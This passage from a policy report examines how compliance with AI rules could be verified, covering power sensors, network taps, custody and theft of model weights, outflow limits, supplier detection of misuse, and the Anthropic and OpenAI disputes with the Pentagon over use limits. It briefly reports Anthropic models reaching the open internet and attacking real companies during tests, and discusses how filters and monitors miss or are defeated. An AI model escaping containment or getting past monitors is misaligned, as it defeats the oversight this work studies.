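Daley wants evidence of compliance to be technically separable from the inspected side's secrets, because he doesn't think it is enough for inspectors to promise to ignore whatever else they learn. He also wants the inspected side to be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, a passive splitter in the fibre meets this demand by letting the company see every hash that goes to the inspector and confirm that nothing else is leaving. The amount of traffic may still show how busy the site is.

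Power sensors might meet it too. Gargiulo and Kulp sampled the current 10 million times a second, but their classifier did almost as well when they kept only one reading in 256. Inspectors could agree to use a slower sensor, which should collect less information they don't need. Someone would first have to show that the slower readings no longer reveal the secrets. Daley says it is still conjecture that any of this would hold up against a determined state.

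These replies ease the trade-off, and they are probably enough for a government inspecting its own companies, because it can punish an inspector who leaks. Between rivals, the methods that reveal least tend to be ones that nobody has yet built or seriously tried to defeat.

### How soon it could work

In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that five years of serious effort could make rules on data centre computing verifiable. They deliberately made the problem harder by assuming that developers can train across many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, and that a treaty might have to cover secret military and intelligence work. Their main proposal needs special verification hardware in the data centres as well as the shared facility.

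Baker and colleagues were similarly hopeful about the long run. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough by itself:

- security features in the chips
- network taps
- sensors such as power meters, combined with re-running
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The layers that rely on people could start soonest, although nobody knows how well they would work against a small and loyal group. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Their estimates cover operations that use thousands of chips for several months, so they give less assurance about smaller operations.

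Scher and Thiergart agree that most of the technology needs years of work, but argue that governments need not wait for all of it because physical access can often replace what is missing. This is convincing for some claims, since inspectors on site can count chips, put up cameras and replace fast cables with slow ones. But they cannot tell by looking at a running chip whether the model in its memory is the approved one. Physical access is most useful for checking simple rules, and a requirement to keep the machines off is the simplest.

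David (in Somerville) (2026) argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that if governments agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and send inspectors to make sure. Better tools would later allow the centres to reopen for permitted work. Shutting down a data centre also stops the customer service and medical research that run on the same chips, so a pause would disrupt far more now than it would once the tools were ready. David says he is not an expert, but his reasoning fits the evidence above.

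In 2026, pilot projects began putting some of these tools on real hardware. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the builders as a small group of engineers. Amodo is assembling a rack of H200 chips with network taps and Karvonen and colleagues' method for checking answers. Amodo's account of the project gives no results. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment. That team controls the test plan and publishes its findings, including failures.

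The recordings by Kimpson and by Gargiulo and Kulp came from a single H200 that Amodo hosts, so even a rack is a larger test, though still far from 100,000 chips whose owner wants to cheat. Lucid's pilot is likely to be the more informative of the two for a government deciding what to rely on, because the people judging the equipment are trying to break it.

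## Who holds the model weights

An outsider who cannot tell what a chip is computing can still ask who is able to run the model, which depends on who holds the weights. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can record each customer's requests, refuse them or close the account, but it loses these controls once the customer has the weights.

Inspectors can check who holds a model's weights as a proxy for how the model is used. Nobody can directly verify a promise that a model will not help with cyberattacks if thousands of people run it on their own machines, but if only one company can run it, inspectors at least know where to look.

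Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. According to a RAND (2024) study of how to protect weights from theft, the computing to train GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also needs the model's general design, but may be able to work it out from the weights.

### Why stocktaking fails

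Nuclear inspectors can take stock because plutonium doesn't multiply or disappear, apart from slow decay at a known rate. For each part of a plant they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 120 and ships 90, it should have 530 left. If inspectors measure 522, then 8 kilograms are missing, which is the amount the IAEA treats as significant.

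Measurement errors limit this method. A large plant can separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium from spent fuel a year, so an error of 1 per cent comes to 80 kilograms. The IAEA therefore adds seals and cameras, which show whether anyone has opened a container or moved something between measurements.

An inspector can't detect the theft of model weights by examining the original file, because copying leaves it in place and its hash unchanged. Counting copies doesn't work either, because a company with a popular model loads the weights onto thousands of chips and makes new copies whenever it adds or repairs a server. Checking a register can reveal that chips have been smuggled, but not that weights have been copied.

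Nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras to support their accounting of material, but inspectors of model weights would have to rely on such measures entirely. They would have to establish that nobody could have taken a copy out, by checking the exits from the building, the people and programs that can read the file, and the amount of data that leaves.

A theft of model weights may leave little evidence. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a model. RAND cites these cases as one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the best of their time. The public knows about both leaks because the leakers published the files, whereas a spy would have kept the theft secret.

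### Limiting the outflow

A model's size makes it harder to steal. Take a model with a trillion parameters, which are the individual numbers in its weights. At one byte each they fill a terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. If the data centre's hardware lets out no more than 10 gigabytes a day, the file needs at least

1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 days

to leave through the network, even if the thief uses the entire allowance.

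The limit works even if nobody knows how the thief got in. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that. But a thief might settle for a compressed copy that works slightly less well, which at half a byte per parameter would take only 50 days to send out. The limit also has to cover all of a company's sites together, because ten sites allowed 10 gigabytes a day each could let out 100 gigabytes a day.

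Text sent to honest customers counts against the same allowance. At about four bytes per token, 10 gigabytes holds 2.5 billion tokens, which is plenty for a company's own researchers. A public service that wrote a trillion tokens a day would send out 4,000 gigabytes, four times the size of the 1,000-gigabyte model. Text compresses much better than weights do, but even with tenfold compression the service would need an allowance of 400 gigabytes a day, which would let someone copy out the whole model in two and a half days.

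*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests a way to serve the public under a tighter limit. The most capable model would answer only short questions from a weaker model, which would write the full reply to the customer. This would protect the best weights, but customers would get less of the best model's work.

Anthropic introduced what it called preliminary outflow controls in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the controls limit the flow of data out of the places where it keeps model weights, and its security systems can block traffic that looks unusual. At that stage, the protection depended partly on detecting the theft. Anthropic expected to lower the limits later until it would be very difficult to finish stealing the weights before being detected.

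In the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter version, in which hardware would cap the outflow at a rate that makes theft impractical even if nobody detects it. Any larger transfer between sites would have to travel on encrypted disks. They warn that this might rule out training one model across several sites, or limit the exchange between sites to something like one delivery of disks a day. They note that the cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. That is a reasonable assumption for a laboratory's internal research model, their main concern, but not for a popular chatbot.

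These measures protect an owner that wants to keep its weights. A treaty or an export licence may also have to stop the owner from giving them away, and the owner controls the building. An outsider would then need to inspect and seal the device that limits how much data leaves, and watch for disks being carried out. The traffic recorder that Cankaya and colleagues designed could help with this.

### Four ways to supply a model

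How much anyone can see of a model's use depends on how the developer supplies it.

| Arrangement | What the supplier sees | What an outside inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the supplier | Every request and answer | The site's security and outflow, and the use made of the model if the supplier opens its logs |
| Hosted by the customer but sealed | Whatever the sealed software reports | Signed evidence of which model and software are running |
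| Held by the customer | Nothing after delivery, unless the contract gives it access | The customer's sites and records, if the customer agrees |
| Openly published | Nothing | The model itself, but not who runs it or why |

A supplier keeps the most control when it hosts the model itself. Harack and colleagues expect that when one state shares AI resources with another, the deal will depend mainly on whether the recipient can show that it won't misuse them. A state that offers access through its own servers needs less reassurance, because it can monitor how the model is used and cut off access. The recipient has to accept that a foreign supplier may read its requests and can end the service at any time.

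Sealed hosting is a compromise in which the supplier encrypts the weights and sends them to the customer's data centre. The chips there use attestation to show which software they have loaded. If it is the approved version, the supplier releases a key, and the chips decrypt the weights inside protected memory. The customer can use the model but cannot read or copy the weights. The approved software can also block certain requests, or stop working unless the supplier renews the key every month.

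An inspector could check the same attestation, which makes sealed hosting the most promising arrangement for a licence or treaty, although for now it is better suited to ordinary business customers. The customer has physical possession of the machines, and Thiergart and colleagues note that makers of commercial AI chips do not design them to resist physical attacks. Nvidia's Blackwell chips also depend on a separate processor to isolate their memory and check their code. Current designs cannot prevent someone from combining several permitted operations to extract data that none of them would reveal alone.

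If the customer simply holds the files, the supplier relies on the contract. The supplier may have a right to visit, but a visit cannot establish that no employee has made a copy, as Mistral's experience suggests. The supplier can hide a distinguishing mark in each customer's version, which helps trace a leaked copy once it appears in public.

### Licences on published weights

Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them, and compliance with any licence ban on certain uses rests only on the user's declaration. Meta's licence for Llama 2 prohibited military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at an academy of the People's Liberation Army, had adapted a Llama model to gather and process military intelligence. Meta said this use was unauthorised, but it had no logs to examine or account to close. Outsiders knew about the work because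 the researchers had described it in a paper.

Counting chips would not have helped much. The trillion-parameter model in the example would fit in the memory of 13 H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each. That is two ordinary servers, far too few for the inspections described earlier to detect. Running the same model for millions of people would take many more chips, so a chip register could still limit large-scale use.

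Publishing the weights makes some other claims easier to check. Researchers can test what the model can do without the developer's permission, and they don't have to wonder whether they have the real model. An inspector who wants to confirm which model a server is running can compare it with her own copy. Outsiders still learn almost nothing about how people use the model.

### Proving that a model is gone

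A government might order a company to destroy a model, or two states might agree to delete theirs. South Africa did something comparable when it dismantled its six nuclear bombs around 1990 and then let in the IAEA. All the highly enriched uranium its enrichment plant had made still had to be somewhere, so inspectors could compare the plant's production records with what remained. They found no sign that any was missing.

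An inspector can at most show that a particular machine no longer holds a model's weights. She sends the machine enough random data to fill all its storage, then asks for the data back. A machine with 10 terabytes of storage can't return 10 terabytes of random data and still have room for the weights. The test works only if she knows how much storage the machine has, and it can't detect copies kept elsewhere, such as on a disconnected disk.

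Regulators have had to rely on sworn statements. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, which made a photo app, to delete face recognition software it had developed with users' photos and to confirm the deletion in writing under penalty of perjury. The penalty gives a company and its staff a strong reason to be honest, but the confirmation is still a declaration. It would carry much less weight coming from a rival government that no court could punish.

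Deletion of the weights is more credible if outsiders have controlled the file from the start. Suppose developers trained the model inside a sealed site that capped how much data could leave, and stored the weights only in encrypted form, with the key in hardware that inspectors could examine. Destroying the key would then make every encrypted copy useless. This evidence would be only as good as the seals, and nobody can retroactively seal a model that has already been on ordinary servers for a year.

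### What suppliers catch

There is good evidence that a supplier can detect serious misuse of a model it hosts. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its coding tool and traced it to a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic reported that November that the attackers had used its Claude model to target about 30 organisations, with the model doing an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, closed the accounts and notified the affected organisations, but a small number of the break-ins had already succeeded.

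Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers further operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, which Anthropic linked to Russian espionage, the operators had Claude rebuild their malware automatically whenever security software recognised it. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the group had targeted or planned to target, including ministries, embassies and drone makers. The company could describe the group's tools and working habits because so much of the work had gone through its service.

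OpenAI publishes similar reports. In October 2025 it said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024.

The number of operations a company catches does not show how many it misses, so forty networks could be nearly all of them or a small fraction. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it had found, so they aren't representative even of the misuse it detected. In one case, criminals used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

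A rough estimate of the miss rate would need a second, independent set of detections. Suppose a supplier has caught 100 operations, and security firms working from the victims' side have found 20 that used the same supplier's model. If 12 of those 20 are also on the supplier's list, the supplier is catching about 60 per cent, which implies that it missed about 67 of roughly 167 operations. The 60 per cent figure is probably too high, because careless attackers are easier for both sides to catch. No company appears to have published such an estimate, though the data for one exists. In July 2026, for example, Microsoft published its own account of how the Russian group attacked people through hotel wifi.

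Suppliers could also plant simulated attacks and count how many their monitors find. Anthropic has run a related test on the filters that block help with biological weapons. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that an automated system for attacking these filters matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons. This is a demanding test of whether someone can get past the filters, but it does not measure how often real users do so undetected.

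Other evidence suggests the miss rate could be substantial. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the company's search for cases in which its own models had reached the open internet. Anthropic flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review and did not find an incident from January until August. If a company can take seven months to find out what its own models did, it may well overlook a customer who is trying to hide. Filters also work only when they are switched on, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a very large gap in their use.

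Outsiders have few ways to test a supplier's account. After Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had attacked real companies during tests, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked in a letter whether the company could affirm that these were the only ones. It also asked which periods and models were covered by the 141,006 test runs Anthropic had reviewed. Chip inspectors also have trouble confirming that an account is complete, but here the supplier has all the evidence.

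### How secure is the custody?

A supplier may be monitoring its own copy of the weights while a thief runs a stolen one. RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five levels of security according to the attackers each could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Most professional hackers who are looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees |
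| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state agencies |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable state agencies |

Thiergart and colleagues compare an attack of the last kind to the work of 1,000 experts over several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion. In their draft, they try to turn level 5 into detailed requirements, including isolated networks and special buildings. The task force behind the draft wants companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. Some of the work has to start years ahead because new buildings and chip designs take that long.

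The levels are awkward to audit because they describe results, such as a foreign intelligence agency failing to steal the weights, which an auditor cannot observe. She can check specific measures, such as whether two people must approve access to the weights or whether a data centre has guards. RAND presents its lists of measures as a starting point for security teams, not a complete standard, and says that judging which real systems meet a level is difficult and even controversial.

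Companies' public claims stop well short of RAND's level 5. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had put in place more than 100 controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. That is closest to level 3, although Anthropic said it still had to improve its defences against more sophisticated insiders. An earlier edition of its safety policy also left the company itself to evaluate whether its weights were well enough protected.

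Anthropic has softened its promises about higher security levels. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that the company's 2026 safety policy treats RAND's level 4 as a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that some measures make sense only if its competitors adopt them too. GovAI stresses that Anthropic did not lower any protection it already had. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had built prototypes of isolated research environments but had given less attention to physical security. It says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers", which is probably true of every company.

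Outside checks of these claims are limited. Large AI companies hold general information security certificates, which involve auditors examining their controls, but the certificates do not establish whether a state could steal the weights. No leading company appears to have published an independent audit placing it at one of RAND's levels. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the trust that oversees the company has been able to request an external review of its risk reports. The trust had not done so when The Next Web looked into it.

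Outside review can expose weaknesses in a developer's report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on material that Anthropic had not published, and concluded that this part of the February 2026 report did not adequately support its own conclusion. However, METR was examining the risk that models might automate research, not the security of the weights.

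Some of the secrecy is justified. Anthropic removes details from the public version of its roadmap partly to avoid helping attackers, and gives the full version to its board, trustees and permanent staff. An auditor could read these details in confidence and publish only a verdict.

### Watching use means watching users

A supplier that holds the model weights can check how the model is used because it can read what people ask. Those people include patients, lawyers and journalists, and nearly all of them are doing nothing wrong. A government could also use the supplier's records to find its critics. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraint could expose sensitive information and concentrate power.

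Detecting misuse is even harder if it is rare. Suppose one conversation in a million is malicious, and an automatic filter catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others. Out of a billion conversations, it would flag 900 malicious ones and about a million innocent ones. A person or another program would then have to review more than a thousand harmless conversations for each malicious one.

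Suppliers can reduce the intrusion by searching only for a narrow class of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's biological weapons filters do. They can also run the filter inside protected memory so that only an alert comes out. Anthropic has described another system, Clio, in which a model summarises conversations, removes personal details and shows analysts only groups of similar conversations above a minimum size. Clio is useful for spotting a pattern across many accounts, but less useful for catching one careful person.

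Deleting records quickly protects users best, but it conflicts most directly with verification, because nobody can investigate a conversation after the supplier has deleted it. Anthropic wrote in its roadmap in May 2026 that it had begun a major project, for safety reasons, to improve its data retention for certain future models. It also aims to have a system by January 2027 that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement. Fewer employees would then read private conversations, but software would examine more conversations and look for connections between users.

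These measures make monitoring more tolerable for ordinary customers, as long as an independent party checks that the supplier follows them. They are unlikely to satisfy an army or an intelligence service, which may refuse to let any company see its requests. Suppliers are therefore least likely to be able to monitor their most sensitive users, a problem that also affects the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies.

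### A head start of about four months

The other objection is that custody protects a capability only until someone publishes an equally good model. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. If a closed model became able to find serious software flaws in January, an attacker might expect to download a similar model in May and run it unmonitored.

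Because the closed model's lead is only four months, custody can be useful even if it only delays theft. An outflow limit that delays a thief by 100 days uses up most of the time in which the stolen model would be better than any free one. Software companies could also use those four months to repair the flaws that the closed model finds. Custody would do little to enforce a permanent ban on some use of AI, because free models would catch up after four months and the ban would then depend on users' word.

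The lag is also an average for general ability. It may be longer for a particular dangerous skill, especially if the developers of open models leave the relevant material out of training. The lag depends on developers choosing to publish their models, so it would probably grow if governments persuaded the few developers of the best open models to stop.

Even then, rivals could catch up without taking any weights. They can train a model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation, which Anthropic includes among the kinds of misuse it has disrupted. Methods are even harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) points out that a company can keep its weights on a few secure servers, but its methods are also in its documents and its researchers' heads, and may leak in casual conversation. An inspector who verified that every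 existing model's weights were perfectly secure would still not know how soon someone else could build another model.

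## Use limits in contracts with the Pentagon

The best-documented attempt to restrict how a customer uses AI is Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. By January 2026 the company's terms let them use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human control. A supplier usually sees more of how a model is used than any other outsider, so if Anthropic could not check these limits, other outsiders probably could not either.

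### "All lawful uses"

In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment of Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include similar wording. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

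The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives both sides' reasons. Anthropic thought Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, and argued that AI allows surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon said that military decisions belong to the president and his appointees, and feared that a supplier might disable or alter a model during an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, also said Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception. In a CBS News interview quoted in Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026), he said that law and Pentagon policy already barred both uses and that "you have to trust your military to do the right thing."

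On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for publicly criticising the government. She also found that the first statute covers sabotage by an adversary and does not apply to a company that openly insists on its contract terms.

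A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the second statute covers any person who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, regardless of motive. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

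On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government asked it to refuse. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing.

### What Anthropic could see

The lawsuits showed that Anthropic could see little of how the Pentagon used Claude. According to Judge Lin's order, neither side disputed that the company delivered the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. After that, Anthropic could not read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The order calls the limits on use "purely contractual".

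Anthropic could train Claude to refuse some requests, which the appeals court objected to. But the company would not learn about a request from Claude's refusal, so training might prevent some breaches without helping to detect the rest.

Anthropic could still ask questions, but doing so carried a risk. One of its executives commented on a military operation to a software firm that supported the Pentagon. Michael's memo justifying the designation listed the comment among its reasons, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

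### OpenAI's published terms

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February and amended on 2 March, describes these main terms:

- The Pentagon may use the models for all lawful purposes.
- The models run only in the cloud, never on "edge" devices such as a computer inside a drone.
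- OpenAI controls a "safety stack", which includes classifiers, programs that sort requests or answers into acceptable and suspicious ones.
- OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop".
- OpenAI can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks it.

The amendment prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data the government buys. It also records the Pentagon's assurance that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), will not use the service without a new agreement.

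OpenAI says the arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, and that this makes them more enforceable than Anthropic's. The arrangement gives OpenAI more ways to check how its models are used than a contract and a delivered model would. In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater", but he was a competitor whose company the Pentagon had just cut off.

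OpenAI's claim depends on four premises:

1. OpenAI sees the requests.
2. A request reveals its purpose.
3. Staff may report what they see.
4. OpenAI can act on what they report.

### Who reads the requests

If OpenAI's classifiers check every request, the company has an automatic form of oversight that Anthropic lacked. However, the published terms do not state who receives the alerts. This matters because Claude Gov also scored prompts, but the scores stayed with the customer. The terms also omit how many cleared employees OpenAI has on the project, how many requests they read and how long anyone keeps the logs. The government decides who gets a clearance, so it has some control over who can read the requests.

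A request may also reach the model through another company's software. Palantir operates the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI* reports that analysts used Maven to search satellite images and drone footage, and that the data then went to Claude and other models, which helped identify possible targets. In a system like this, the model's supplier might see the data and the instruction but not why the analyst wanted the answer.

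Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that if a developer's model reaches the military through a contractor such as Palantir, a separate agreement between the two companies may govern its use and give the developer different rights. The Pentagon can also choose another supplier for a sensitive task, since Google and xAI have accepted "lawful" use too. At best, OpenAI could verify only what the Pentagon does with OpenAI's own models.

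### The same query about two phones

Suppose OpenAI can read every request, and a Pentagon analyst has a table of phone locations from a data broker. The table labels each phone with a number, and the list that matches numbers to names is on another computer. The analyst asks the model where phone 4471 is at night and which other phones are often nearby. That phone belongs to a foreign intelligence officer living in Washington. The next day she asks the same question about phone 4472, which belongs to an American journalist in the same apartment building.

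Although the requests differ by only one digit and the model performs the same task for both, the first may be ordinary counter-intelligence and the second may violate OpenAI's contract.

Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 such requests are forbidden, so the odds that any one of them is forbidden are 1 to 99. The rule for updating the odds after reading a request is

new odds = old odds × (chance of this text if forbidden ÷ chance of this text if permitted).

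The text of a request is equally likely whether the request is forbidden or permitted, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds that the request is forbidden remain 1 to 99. If a classifier flags 1,000 requests, about ten will be forbidden, and an employee who reads all 1,000 will have no way to tell which ones.

Knowing the phone owner's name would help OpenAI judge whether the analyst had complied with the contract, but it would not be enough. American courts can authorise surveillance of a citizen who works for a foreign power, so OpenAI would also need to know what legal authority the analyst had. And because the contract prohibits only intentional surveillance, OpenAI would need to know whether she realised that the phone was an American's. Tillipman warns that this qualifier could nullify the prohibition. If information about Americans is collected as a by-product of a broader task,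 compliance may depend on how the government describes the task.

The Pentagon could label each request with the target's nationality and the legal authority for the search. These labels would be declarations, and OpenAI would have to compare a sample of them with the government's case files to check them. The published terms don't give OpenAI access to those files.

Large-scale surveillance is easier to notice. If analysts asked the model about every phone in Ohio, the number of requests and the coordinates would stand out, so OpenAI's classifiers may well catch a crude attempt at mass surveillance. But a more careful user could ask the model to write a program that tracks phones, then run it on the agency's own computers. OpenAI would see one ordinary request for code, however many phones the program later tracked. The military already uses models to write software. Military Times' *Hegseth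 wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was popular in the Pentagon and that Maven used several workflows built with it.

Purchased location data was an issue in the negotiations. An unnamed source told Axios that the Pentagon's last offer would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of Americans' location, browsing and financial data (*Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"*, 2026). OpenAI's amendment prohibits deliberate tracking with such data. This makes the rule clearer, but OpenAI would still have to determine whose phone the data came from.

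The exclusion of the NSA should be easier to check, because it depends on who uses the service rather than on their purpose. OpenAI can refuse to open an account for the agency, although it may not know if someone in another office passes answers to the NSA.

### What cleared staff may say

Suppose an OpenAI engineer happens to recognise phone 4472 as the journalist's. If the request is classified, she could go to prison for telling a newspaper about it. She could take her concern to an inspector general or, through set procedures, to the intelligence committees in Congress. The published terms don't specify whether she could tell OpenAI's own executives, some of whom may not have the necessary clearance.

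It is also unclear how often staff would notice anything. OpenAI describes its researchers as "in the loop", which could mean they review individual requests. It also says they will help improve the systems over time, which they could do without reading many requests.

Even if OpenAI verified that the Pentagon was keeping its promise, the public would have to take the company's word for it. Secrecy might prevent OpenAI from publishing the evidence, and a company that wants to keep a large customer has a reason to describe its findings favorably.

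### Blocking a request or ending the contract

OpenAI has two main ways to respond to a breach. Its safety stack could block the request, or the company could end the contract.

Tillipman thinks the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection on paper, because it could stop a forbidden use before it happens. But she asks which term would prevail if the filters blocked something lawful. Hegseth's January memo told the Pentagon to use models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, which suggests he would expect lawful use to take priority over the filters. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees he hoped the quality of its models would persuade the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them."

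A supplier can end the contract only after the breach that justifies ending it, and in wartime it may not be able to end it at all. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. Hegseth had also warned Anthropic that he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Any supplier thinking of confronting the Pentagon now also knows about Anthropic's designation, which the company told the court could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

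The Pentagon's position is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's. The Pentagon said it feared that Anthropic could interfere with a model in the middle of an operation, although the evidence before Judge Lin was that Anthropic could not. OpenAI says it runs the filters and can update them, which sounds much closer to the power that the Pentagon feared. Tillipman believes that the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms because they removed the risk of being cut off mid-operation. If she is right, the filters probably cannot block a use that the Pentagon considers lawful, because otherwise the risk would remain.

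### Who decides what is lawful

Tillipman mainly objects that OpenAI's limits refer to laws and policies that the Pentagon interprets. The clause on autonomous weapons, for example, prohibits the model from directing them independently only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Anthropic wanted prohibitions that didn't depend on such laws and policies.

OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they exist today, so the limits will still apply if the government later relaxes the rules. It also says the Pentagon made clear in the talks that it considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. Fixing the rules in their current form would protect against later policy changes, but the government could still reinterpret the existing rules.

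OpenAI has published only extracts from the contract, and Tillipman notes that without the full text nobody outside can judge how the freeze works. OpenAI also has not said what type of contract it is. Ordinary federal contracts come with standard dispute procedures, while the more flexible agreements that the Pentagon reportedly uses for AI have only the procedures that the parties negotiate. Outsiders therefore can't be sure exactly what the Pentagon has promised or whether it is keeping the promise.

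Michael's request for trust is better supported than it may seem, because inspectors general, judges and congressional committees can examine classified files. They could find out who owned phone 4472 and why the analyst wanted to know. A software supplier is poorly placed to do this, and many people would not want a private company to supervise the military. But these public bodies mainly check whether the government has obeyed the law, and Anthropic argued that the law has not caught up with AI. Enforcing a contract limit stricter than the law would require someone with similar access to classified files.

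### What the cloud rules out

OpenAI can verify the restriction to the cloud better than any other part of its arrangement, because it should know whether it has handed over the model's weights. But the restriction prevents less than OpenAI suggests.

| Possible use | Does cloud-only deployment prevent it? |
|---|---|
| A drone carries the model and attacks without a data link | Yes, as long as nobody copies the weights |
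| A model in the cloud sends targets to a connected weapon | No, though delays and jamming make some versions impractical |
| A model proposes targets and an officer approves them | No, and the contract allows it |
| A model analyses Americans' location data | No, because this work normally happens in a data centre anyway |

OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need to run the model on the device. This is true of a drone that has to steer around obstacles while an enemy jams its radio. Even with a working link, a drone flying at 50 metres a second would travel 100 metres while it waited two seconds for an answer from a remote model.

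Choosing a target is often less urgent. A model in the cloud could select a building from satellite images and send its coordinates to a missile unit an hour later. If nobody reviewed the choice before launch, the weapon would be autonomous in the sense that matters to most critics. Claude was already proposing targets through Maven during the war with Iran, according to a Washington Post report that Tillipman cites. The model's output would look the same whether an officer studied each proposal or approved it without reading it.

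The contract's other safeguards would have to cover these cases. OpenAI could look for requests to select targets, and it could ask how the Pentagon reviews the answers. But the review takes place outside the model, so OpenAI would again depend on the Pentagon's records.

### Has the Pentagon stopped using Claude?

Outsiders had trouble establishing when the Pentagon stopped using Claude, even though a complete ban on a product should be easier to check than a limit on what it is used for, because any use at all breaches a ban.

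Hegseth's six-month deadline ran out in late August. On 11 September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the move was still under way. On 5 October, an official told the BBC that the Pentagon "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". In the BBC's report, carried by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, several people familiar with the matter said that the Pentagon had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. Multiple sources said Claude was embedded in Maven.

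Both accounts could be true if the Pentagon removed the last of the software in the days between. The official was answering a question from the BBC, whose sources had already said Claude was still in wide use. The public therefore learned about the delay from people willing to talk to journalists, much as arms inspectors have often learned of hidden programmes from defectors.

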